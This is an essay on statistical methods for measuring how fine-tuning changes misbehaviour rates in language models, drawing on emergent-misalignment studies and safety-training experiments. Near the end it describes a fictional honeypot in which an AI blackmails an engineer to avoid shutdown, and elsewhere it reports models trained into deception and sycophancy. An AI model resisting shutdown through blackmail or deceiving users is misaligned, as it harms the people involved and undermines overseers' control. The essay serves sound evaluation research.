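The researchers wanted to count only misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data, so they had GPT-5 sort every prompt into one of fifteen subject categories, checked the labels by hand, and removed the prompts that shared a subject with the training data. This left 98% of the prompts for insecure code, but only half for a dataset of made-up facts, which touched on nearly every subject. If fewer than 100 prompts remained for a behaviour, the researchers dropped that behaviour from the dataset's average. They also dropped sycophancy for the models trained to be sycophantic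 and hallucination for those trained to hallucinate. They calculated the starting model's rate on the remaining prompts only, so r and r′ are always measured on the same set.

Harmful training produced an average shift of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for the benign controls. One exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. The secure-code dataset was the only control that did not reuse the harmful dataset's prompts, so some of the shift attributed to insecure code in this model may come from training on code of any kind.

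Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen's small shift is partly due to its unusual architecture, because their fine-tuning method adjusted a smaller part of its network than of the others.

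### Why the researchers normalised

The eight behaviours had very different baseline rates. Anti-human sentiment started below 1% in every model, so it could rise by almost the full 100 points. Deception started much higher, because its prompts pressure the model to deny something it knows or has been told is true, and the starting models often did. Domingues and colleagues describe the deception baselines as 46% to 70%, though their table lists two models at about 40%. A 20-point rise is therefore a fifth of the possible increase, or headroom, for anti-human sentiment and up to two thirds of it for deception. Dividing the rise by the headroom puts both behaviours on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate.

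The drawback is that a normalised shift can't be read as a number of extra bad answers. Gemma-4-31B had a deception shift of 0.425. From its baseline of 70%, that is 0.425 × 30, or about 13 points, and the measured rise was 12.3 points. From a baseline of 46%, the same shift would be 0.425 × 54, or about 23 points.

The full set of deception results shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

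| Model | Baseline deception rate | Average rise in points | Average headroom-normalised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 57.8% | 27.3 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 35.3 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.7% | 34.5 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 23.7 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.3% | 12.3 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 17.8 | 0.408 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.2% | 14.1 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 0.2 | 0.005 |

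Ministral-3-14B is the most affected model by the normalised measure but only the third most affected in percentage points. Gemma-4-31B is fifth by the normalised measure and seventh in points. I don't think either ranking is the true one. Before fine-tuning, only about 30% of Gemma-4-31B's scored answers were not labelled deceptive, and harmful training reduced that share by around two fifths, which is a large effect relative to how honest the model was. But someone using the model would notice only about 12 more deceptive answers per hundred.

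### When one behaviour dominates the average

To rank the models, EMERGE averages the shifts over all the behaviours with equal weight. Because deception had the least headroom, normalising enlarged its shifts the most. Before normalisation, deception rose by about 21 points on average, slightly less than anti-human sentiment, discrimination and abusive content. After normalisation, it had by far the largest shift of the eight behaviours, and its share of their total shift rose from about 15% to about 25%.

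The effect is stronger in individual models. Gemma-4-31B has a low overall score, 0.079, and deception accounts for roughly 70% of it. If the score were calculated from plain differences in points, deception would account for about 43%.

In this case, averaging the published differences in points across the eight behaviours ranks all eight models in the same order as the normalised scores do. Domingues and colleagues also checked whether normalising had created the pattern of behaviours rising and falling together, and got nearly the same result from the raw differences. These checks are possible because they published both the baselines and the raw differences.

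One comparison in EMERGE lacks a baseline. To test whether the older, single misalignment rate agrees with its eight shifts, EMERGE ran all 104 fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions and on the larger set of 56. It did not run the starting models on those questions, so it compares a rate after training with a change caused by training. This may account for some of the disagreement between the two measures, including the 21% of dataset pairs that they rank in opposite orders.

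The missing baseline can't account for all of the difference between the two measures. Insecure code scored 0.00 on the eight questions, averaged over the models, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A rate of zero after training can't have risen from a lower one, so measuring the baseline would not reveal an increase on the eight questions, which failed to detect the change.

### Falls need a different denominator

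The headroom-normalised shift works well for rises, which can never exceed 1. Falls have no such limit. If a behaviour drops from 90% to 10%, the shift is

(0.1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −8.

The reverse change, from 10% to 90%, gives 0.89. Suppose fine-tuning worsens seven behaviours, with a shift of 0.5 each, and lowers the rate of an eighth behaviour from 90% to 10%, a shift of −8. The average shift is about −0.56, which suggests a safer model even though seven of the eight behaviours got worse.

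EMERGE had no such extreme case. Its highest baseline was 70.3%, so no shift could fall much below −2.4, and harmful training mostly raised rates. A benchmark for safety training would have this problem immediately, because researchers there hope to see large falls from high baselines.

In 1925 the entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed a way to measure how well insect sprays work, given that some insects die without any spray. If 20% die on untreated plants and 60% on sprayed ones, the spray killed half of the insects that would otherwise have lived (40 of every 80). This is the same calculation as the headroom-normalised shift. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the idea from Abbott to Sheps, a Canadian physician and statistician who argued in 1958 that harms and benefits need different denominators. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so its effect should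 be measured as a share of those people. For a polio vaccine, the denominator should be the people who would otherwise have caught polio, since only they can be protected.

For language models, that means dividing a rise by the headroom and a fall by the baseline. A formula that switches between the two already exists in medical statistics, and Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, recommend it under the name "switch relative risk":

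- if r′ is above r, the effect is (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r);
- if r′ is below r, the effect is (r′ − r) ÷ r;
- if they are equal, the effect is 0.

With this formula, a rise from 10% to 90% is 0.89 and a fall from 90% to 10% is −0.89. The average for the eight behaviours above becomes about 0.33, which correctly indicates that most of them got worse.

The switch can bias the average effect when training changes little. At a baseline of 90%, a rise of one point counts as 0.10, while a fall of one point counts as about −0.01. Rates vary by chance, so if several behaviours have high baselines and training changed none of them, their average effect will still tend to be above zero. Dividing by the headroom in both directions, as EMERGE does, avoids this bias because equal rises and falls cancel. That may be the better choice for a researcher who mainly expects small changes.

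Sheps's reading of a 0.5 shift, that training spoiled half of the answers that would otherwise have been fine, also assumes that training didn't repair any bad ones. If training did both, the shift reflects only the net result. A researcher who has both models can partly check this assumption by comparing them prompt by prompt to see whether some prompts improved.

### What medical researchers have learned about baselines

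Doctors often know roughly how likely a patient is to fall ill without treatment, and want to combine that risk with a published effect to predict what the treatment will do for that patient. The prediction works only if the effect, in whatever form it was published, stays about the same for patients with different baseline risks. Researchers who fine-tune language models similarly hope that an effect measured on one test set will predict the effect on another.

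On average, relative measures carry over somewhat better between studies than differences in percentage points do. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, re-analysed 64,929 meta-analyses, each of which pools several studies of one medical question. They estimated that the studies' results varied no more than chance would explain in 48% of the meta-analyses with differences in percentage points, and in about 56% with relative risks or odds ratios. The gap is modest, and Zhao and colleagues present it only as supporting evidence, because their measure of variation is uncertain when there are few studies or few events.

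Relative effects aren't always stable either. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, an analysis of 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs, estimated that the same reduction in cholesterol cut cardiovascular events by 36% in groups where 1% of untreated people had one each year, but by only 13% in groups where 3% did. Multiplying each cut by its baseline gives about 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points a year, so the absolute reduction was almost the same at both baselines. Which measure is stable seems to depend on the treatment, and I know of no reason to expect fine-tuning to be simpler.

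The reporting guidance for randomised trials in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect for yes-or-no outcomes, because no measure is reliably stable and neither is enough alone. The difference in points depends heavily on the baseline, which varies between populations. The relative effect hides how common the outcome was, and both doctors and the public tend to overestimate a treatment's benefit when they see only that number. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* points out that a 20% relative reduction can mean a fall from 80% to 64% or from 5% to 4%. In the second case, a drug company would understandably prefer to advertise the 20% reduction rather than the one-point fall.

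The advice is old and easy to follow, but reviews of published trials have found that only 8% to 20% of them follow it, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. Researchers who fine-tune language models could do much better with little effort, because they usually have both rates when they write the paper.

### Publish both rates and choose the measure first

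For every test set, researchers should publish the rates before and after training, with the number of answers used to calculate each. A reader can calculate all four measures from those two rates, but can't recover the rates from any one measure. A table covering eight behaviours and several models will be large, but it can go in an appendix, as EMERGE's does.

A plot can show the same information at a glance. *Effect Model Law* describes one that L'Abbé, Detsky and O'Rourke suggested in 1987, in which each point is a trial, the horizontal axis is the rate in the untreated group, and the vertical axis is the rate in the treated group. For language models, each point would be a test set. Points on the diagonal show no change, and points below it show a fall. The pattern can also suggest which measure is stable across the sets. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship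 between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that a constant relative effect produces a straight line and a constant odds ratio produces a curve. The straight line passes through the corner where both rates are 0%. A constant headroom-normalised shift also produces a straight line, but it passes through the corner where both rates are 100%.

Researchers should also choose the summary measure before they see the results. With four measures and several test sets, someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a combination that makes an intervention look impressive, and may do so without meaning to. A sensible plan names one measure and gives the reason for it. The difference in points suits a claim about how many users will be affected, the relative change suits a claim about how much of an existing problem a safety method removes, and the headroom-normalised shift suits a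 claim about how far harmful training spoils good behaviour. The researchers can then recalculate the result with the other measures. *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* describes this check as especially important when the outcome is rare. If the conclusion changes, they should report that next to the main result.

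## Telling a real change from noise

A published rate is an estimate, so if a researcher repeated the comparison with the same two models, both rates and any measure calculated from them would be slightly different. Before explaining why a rate rose from 15% to 22% after fine-tuning, it is worth checking how often a gap of that size would appear if fine-tuning had no effect.

### Four sources of variation

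Sampled answers, the choice of prompts and the choice of judge can all shift a measured rate. Fine-tuning can shift it too, because it involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples. A number called the seed controls these random choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models.

The usual error bar is based on the standard error, which is √(r(1 − r) ÷ n) for a rate r measured on n answers. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the rate, but it leaves out more sources of uncertainty than most readers assume.

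| Source of variation | Does the ordinary error bar cover it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Yes | More answers |
| Choice of prompts | Only if every answer comes from a different prompt | More prompts, and the same ones for both models |
| Choice of judge | No | Several judges, and the same ones for both models |
| Fine-tuning seed | No | More training runs |

Scores can vary widely between judges. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In the safety test and a second test on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they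 should have been. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce the error from a judge's overall strictness, because that strictness affects every score.

Messing's warning applies mainly to a rate on its own, or to two rates from different judges, because a judge's strictness mostly cancels when the same judge scores both models being compared. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, seems to find the opposite, attributing only 2% to 16% of the noise to the judge. But Kaplan compared two models scored by the same judge, and measured how often that judge scored the same reply differently.

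### What a baseline of 0% rules out

The ordinary formula breaks down when the reference model gives no bad answers, because it then puts the standard error at zero. A better question is how high the true rate could be without making such a clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no bad answers in n independent tries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

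upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If the reference model gives no bad answers out of 50, the upper bound on its true rate is about 6%. Suppose the fine-tuned model then gives three bad answers out of 50. The rise from 0% to 6% may be noise, because a reference model with a true rate of 6% could have produced that 0%. If the two models were identical and gave three bad answers between them, all three would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 independent answers with no bad ones, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

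Small differences near zero are just as hard to detect. Kaplan calculates that an experiment needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%.

The same problem affects single prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, put 5,694 risky requests to Qwen 2.5 7B five times each. The model never gave an unsafe answer to 4,923 of them. In a separate run with 150 answers per request, 790 of those 4,923 drew at least one unsafe answer. The overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, so five answers per request were plenty for estimating the average but far too few for declaring any particular request safe. A request that draws an unsafe answer 2% of the time will draw none in five tries 90% of the time.

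### Two hundred answers may be worth thirty

Now take rates well away from zero. The reference model misbehaves in 15% of 200 answers and the fine-tuned model in 22% of 200. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.9 percentage points.

The rise is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 15, so the results are compatible with both no effect and a near doubling of the rate. For an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference would have to be about 11 points, or 2.8 standard errors.

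Even that is optimistic if the 200 answers are 20 answers to each of 10 prompts. Answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and the intra-prompt correlation measures how much. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are all identical. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

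n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ 6.7, or about 30. If each model gets different prompts, the interval for the rise widens to roughly −13 to 27 points, which is too wide to be much use.

Real test sets show the same effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for three benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Accounting for the grouping increased the standard errors by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Kaplan applies this reasoning to emergent misalignment, arguing that a test with eight questions has only eight independent units, no matter how many answers the researchers sample.

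Giving both models the same prompts recovers much of the lost precision. Some prompts elicit the behavior from almost any model and others from none, and subtracting the two rates prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the models' scores. The next table assumes an intra-prompt correlation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' true per-prompt rates. The 0.9 is plausible when one model is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the other.

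| 200 answers per model | 95% interval for the 7-point rise |
|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 20 answers each, different prompts for each model | −13 to 27 |
| 10 prompts, 20 answers each, same prompts | −2 to 16 |
| 200 prompts, one answer each, different prompts for each model | −1 to 15 |
| 200 prompts, one answer each, same prompts | 0.5 to 13.5 |

All four designs use the same number of answers, but only the last gives an interval that excludes zero. With only 10 prompts, the true intervals are a little wider than this approximation gives.

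A researcher who cares only about those 10 prompts can ignore the variation between prompts. The interval is then about 1 to 13 points, which is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning changed the model's answers to these 10, but doesn't support conclusions about how the model behaves on prompts in general.

Sampling more answers to each prompt becomes more useful once both models get the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, when the questions were paired this way, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models scoring near 50% need to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Either pairing the questions or averaging over repeated answers alone lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers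 it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut for removing randomness, even though the model then gives nearly the same answer each time. Suppose a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%, which triples the variance between questions. The researcher also measures a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

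A good way to check error bars is to compare a model with itself. Kaplan sampled every model twice on the same questions and calculated the difference as though one sample had come from a fine-tuned version. On a test of whether models decline resources and influence they don't need, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance. If a laboratory runs this check and finds "effects" in 10 of 40 comparisons, its error bars are too narrow.

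### The same recipe with another seed

None of these intervals accounts for variation between fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. A researcher can ignore that variation when claiming only that one particular fine-tuned model behaves worse than its starting checkpoint, but to show that training on this data makes models worse, they need to know whether another run would have done the same.

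In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined this with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated each training run five times with different seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. Then they gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

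In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap is sampling noise. If five identical models were each tested on 440 independent requests, their highest and lowest rates would typically differ by 4 or 5 points, and the largest gap in a large experiment will be wider than a typical one. But someone comparing two safety methods with one run each could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the methods.

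Llama was more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed might have found the reverse. Temperature made no clear difference for Mistral.

The main effect was still large enough to distinguish from the noise. Training on Dolly or Alpaca made both open models substantially more harmful with every seed. As a control, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less, which suggests that most of the increase came from the new content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, but Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures there, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself.

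The effect of the seed depends on the measure as well as the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training recipes tested on a 35-billion-parameter model, while the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B twice on harmful medical advice and measured drops of 12.1 and 12.4 points on the self-interest test. Nobody can know in advance how much a measure will vary between seeds, so it makes sense to repeat one training run before testing any variations.

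Sampling more answers from one run can't replace those runs. Suppose the true rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and sampling adds a standard error of 1 point. One run then has a total standard error of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points. Sampling ten times as many answers lowers that only to about 3.0, while averaging five runs lowers it to about 1.4.

### Emergent misalignment in 2 of 12 open models

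Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of how reliably emergent misalignment appears. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples. For each model, they trained one version on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds (one small Llama model has results for only one seed). Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each version's 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

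A positive gap between the two versions' average scores means that insecure code did more damage. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as consistently misaligned if the gap was statistically significant with both seeds. Only two models passed. Three more passed with one seed:

| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
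| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally aligned. It was below 0.001 wherever the table gives no value. GPT-4o, tested separately, had a gap of 2.38. On the original study's eight questions, 7.5% of GPT-4o's answers counted as misaligned after insecure training, compared with 0.2% after secure training. The effect therefore replicated but looked smaller than the original 20%.

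The "only 2 of 12" result is a good reason not to assume that insecure code corrupts every model, but it is less reliable as a count of unaffected models. If each run had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both runs would detect it only 64% of the time, so about a third of truly affected models would fail the test. A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other also doesn't show that the seeds differed. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.9, so the gaps of 1.34 and 2.29 are easily compatible with the same underlying effect. Their average, about 1.8, is significantly above zero if sampling is the only source of noise.

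Those standard errors are also suspiciously large. With 720 completions per version on a 10-point scale, the standard error of a gap can't exceed about 0.26. Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions labelled as code, and a standard error of 1.1 would mean that fewer than 50 completions remained for at least one version of this model. GPT-OSS-20B, which counts as unaffected, has a similar problem. With the second seed, its interval runs from about −2.6 to 1.6, which includes effects larger than Qwen3-235B's. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the interval for the first seed ends near 0.6, so that model seems to have been affected little or not at all.

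It is also unclear whether a different judge would have produced the same list of affected models. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rescored 100 completions, and its scores agreed moderately well with the first judge's. But Schreiber and Goldstein chose those completions to cover the whole range of scores across several models, and they did not rescore enough from each model to tell.

Both consistent cases were models with more than 200 billion parameters, and size correlated with the average gap (r = 0.67 across 13 models, including an estimated size for GPT-4o). The correlation is only suggestive because it depends on a few very large models. The training data seems to matter at least as much. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became significantly misaligned on the same sentences, though that subject is much closer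 to the test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early, but their method relies on a non-significant result. For each affected run, they looked for the latest checkpoint at which the secure and insecure versions did not differ significantly, and called it safe. By then, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average. But p ≥ 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference, and a noisier test would have labelled even more checkpoints "safe". In their follow-up, under system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1.

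A report of "no change" is more informative if it says how large a change could have gone unnoticed. Kaplan does this for a copy of Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model was within 3 points of the control, a copy trained on correct advice. That bound is tight, but it applies only to that setting, since the same model scored 30 points worse than the control with reasoning switched off.

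### Prompts that failed once

Noise can also produce a large, convincing change in a predictable direction. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on half of a set of 1,000 prompts and 30% of the time on the other half. A researcher runs each prompt once and expects 10 failures from the first half and 150 from the second. They keep those 160 prompts as a "hard set", put the model through safety training and test it again.

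If the training does nothing, the expected number of failures on the hard set is 10 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.30, or about 45, which is 28% of 160.

| Prompts, sorted by the first run | First run | Second run, same model |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 that failed | 100% | 28% |
| The 840 that passed | 0% | 14% |
| All 1,000 | 16% | 16% |

Useless training appears to have fixed 72% of the failures. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The prompts failed partly because they were hard and partly by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to the next test. The same effect can also make harmless fine-tuning look damaging. Someone who kept only the prompts that the starting model passed, to get a clean baseline of 0%, would find a failure rate of 14% after harmless fine-tuning and might conclude that it had damaged the model.

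Researchers can correct for this by running the reference model again on the chosen prompts and discarding the answers used to choose them. The fresh baseline on the hard set is 28%. If the trained model scores 20%, training has lowered the rate by 8 points, not 80. If researchers chose the prompts using the trained model's answers, they need to rerun that model as well.

Choosing which behaviour to study has the same effect. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points. Because that was one of the largest changes, Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions before measuring it properly. The drop was then 12 points, still clearly above the noise.

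### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein report that models that started with higher alignment scores lost more alignment during insecure fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.60. If this result is real, it would count against the idea that good initial training protects a model.

The correlation needs a different benchmark from zero, however. Write x for a model's score before training and y for its score after. The change is y − x, so x appears in both of the quantities being compared, once with a minus sign. If the two sets of scores are equally spread and have a correlation of ρ with each other, then

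correlation between x and (y − x) = −√((1 − ρ) ÷ 2).

When the scores before and after are completely unrelated, ρ is 0 and the formula gives −0.71. A table of random numbers would therefore show a stronger "harder they fall" pattern than the one Schreiber and Goldstein found. Their −0.60 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. (If the scores are more spread out after training, the automatic correlation is weaker. With twice the spread and no relationship, it is −0.45.)

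The two quantities do seem to share the initial score, since a fall during fine-tuning is measured from it. The correlation persists after allowing for model size, but that check doesn't remove the initial score from either quantity.

Sampling noise probably isn't the main problem, at least for models with several hundred usable completions. The negative correlation could arise even if the scores were measured perfectly. If fine-tuning moves all the models towards a similar level, well-aligned models would lose the most because they started furthest above it. That would be a real change in the models, but it wouldn't mean that good alignment makes a model fragile.

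The gap between the secure and insecure versions is a cleaner test because the initial score doesn't appear in it. Initial alignment had a correlation of only −0.15 with that gap (p = 0.50). Schreiber and Goldstein report this among the paper's limitations. They suggest that highly aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of further harm.

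That may be right, but the shared term could produce the same pair of correlations without any special sensitivity. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value of 0.002 for the −0.60 correlation suggests. Both p-values match a calculation with 23 data points, one for each model-and-seed combination. But two runs of one model start from the same score, so they are not independent, just as two answers to the same prompt are not. With 12 independent models, a correlation of −0.60 would have a p-value of about 0.04, even when tested against zero, which is the wrong benchmark. The −0.15 correlation is also a noisy estimate. Even if all 23 points were independent, its interval would run from roughly −0.5 to 0.3, so a moderate link between initial alignment and the harm from insecure code remains possible.

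## Comparing two interventions across test sets

Even without sampling noise, the better of two safety interventions on one test set can be the worse on another. The earlier model misbehaves on 10% of easy prompts and 40% of hard ones, so its baseline rate is 13% on the mostly easy test set and 37% on the mostly hard one. Suppose intervention X cuts the failure rate on hard prompts to 4% but doesn't change it on easy ones. Intervention Y cuts the rate to 2% on easy prompts but only to 30% on hard ones.

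| | Mostly easy set | Mostly hard set |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13% | 37% |
| X | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 4% = 9.4% | 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.6% |
| Y | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% | 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2% |

Y beats X on the mostly easy set, but X beats Y by a lot on the mostly hard one. Two teams that each used a different one of these sets would publish opposite rankings, even though both measured correctly.

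If h is the share of hard prompts, X's failure rate in per cent is 10 − 6h and Y's is 2 + 28h. The rates are equal when h is 8 ÷ 34, or about 24%. A company whose users send 5% hard prompts should therefore choose Y, and one whose users send 50% should choose X. The ranking can reverse only because each intervention is better on a different type of prompt. If X were better on both types, it would have the lower failure rate at every value of h.

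### Reversed rates and reversed measures

The ranking of X and Y reverses in the raw rates, so every measure of the effect shows the reversal. Other rankings reverse only when a researcher switches measures, and those reversals have a different cause. Two interventions that start from the same model and face the same test set share a baseline. With the baseline fixed, all four measures fall when the rate after training falls, so they must rank the two interventions in the same order. If two measures disagree about which intervention did more, the baselines must have differed.

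Averaging over several test sets brings different baselines back in. Suppose a model's baseline is 4% on a mild set and 60% on a tempting one, and two methods, P and Q, give these results:

| | Mild set | Tempting set | Average fall in points | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% → 1% | 60% → 50% | 6.5 | 46% |
| Q | 4% → 3% | 60% → 30% | 15.5 | 38% |

P is better on the mild set and Q is better on the tempting one. A reader who sees only the averages will think Q is the better method if the paper reports percentage points, and P if it reports relative changes.

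### Blackmail rates with different baselines

In a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for training that would prevent this sort of behaviour in Claude. They used three honeypot evaluations, fictional scenarios that give a model both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

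Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across the three evaluations. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. That lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts the AI more often reasoned about its values instead of ignoring the chance to misbehave. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

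Plain and reasoned demonstrations are easy to compare because both tests started from Sonnet 4's rate of 22% and used the same evaluations. Plain demonstrations lowered the rate by 7 points, and reasoned ones lowered it by 19.

In a separate experiment, researchers took a pretrained model and trained it first on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model blackmailed in 19% of cases, compared with 65% for a reference model trained without the documents and stories.

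| | Reasoned demonstrations | Constitutional documents and stories |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude Sonnet 4 | A pretrained model |
| Test | Average of three honeypots | Blackmail only |
| Misalignment rate | 22% → 3% | 65% → 19% |
| Fall in points | 19 | 46 |
| Relative fall | 86% | 71% |
| Odds ratio | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Which of these drops is larger depends on the measure. The demonstrations do slightly better on odds ratios, but "about 3%" could mean anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. That range gives odds ratios from 0.09 to 0.13, so rounding alone could account for the difference.

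Picking the right measure wouldn't settle which method is stronger, because the two experiments differ in their starting models, tests and training data. The misbehaviour left in Sonnet 4 had persisted through all of Anthropic's earlier safety training, so it may have been hard to remove. A model with only a little chat training may have had plenty of misbehaviour that almost any good example would fix. But the documents might have worked just as well on Sonnet 4. Nobody can tell from these numbers, because neither method was tested from the other's baseline.

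### Advice instead of honeypots

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a comparison that does support a ranking. They suspected that training on scenarios so close to the test might change the tested behaviour and little else, so they wrote a dataset in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one example, a power grid's head of cybersecurity wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval. Claude has no tools in these conversations and nothing to gain.

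Three million tokens of this advice lowered Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots to about 1%, and so did 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. The starting model and the tests were the same, so it is fair to say that the advice data was about 28 times as efficient per token on this test.

With both methods near 1% on the honeypots, however, that test could no longer show which produced the better model, and it was close to one method's training data. An older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment covers a much wider range of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did clearly better on it than the models trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations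 far from that training. This is weaker evidence because the two products differ in many other ways.

The advice data did better than the honeypot demonstrations only when Claude rewrote each answer, in a final step, to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from plain honeypot demonstrations. Concluding that advice data works better than honeypot demonstrations would therefore be too broad, even for this one model.

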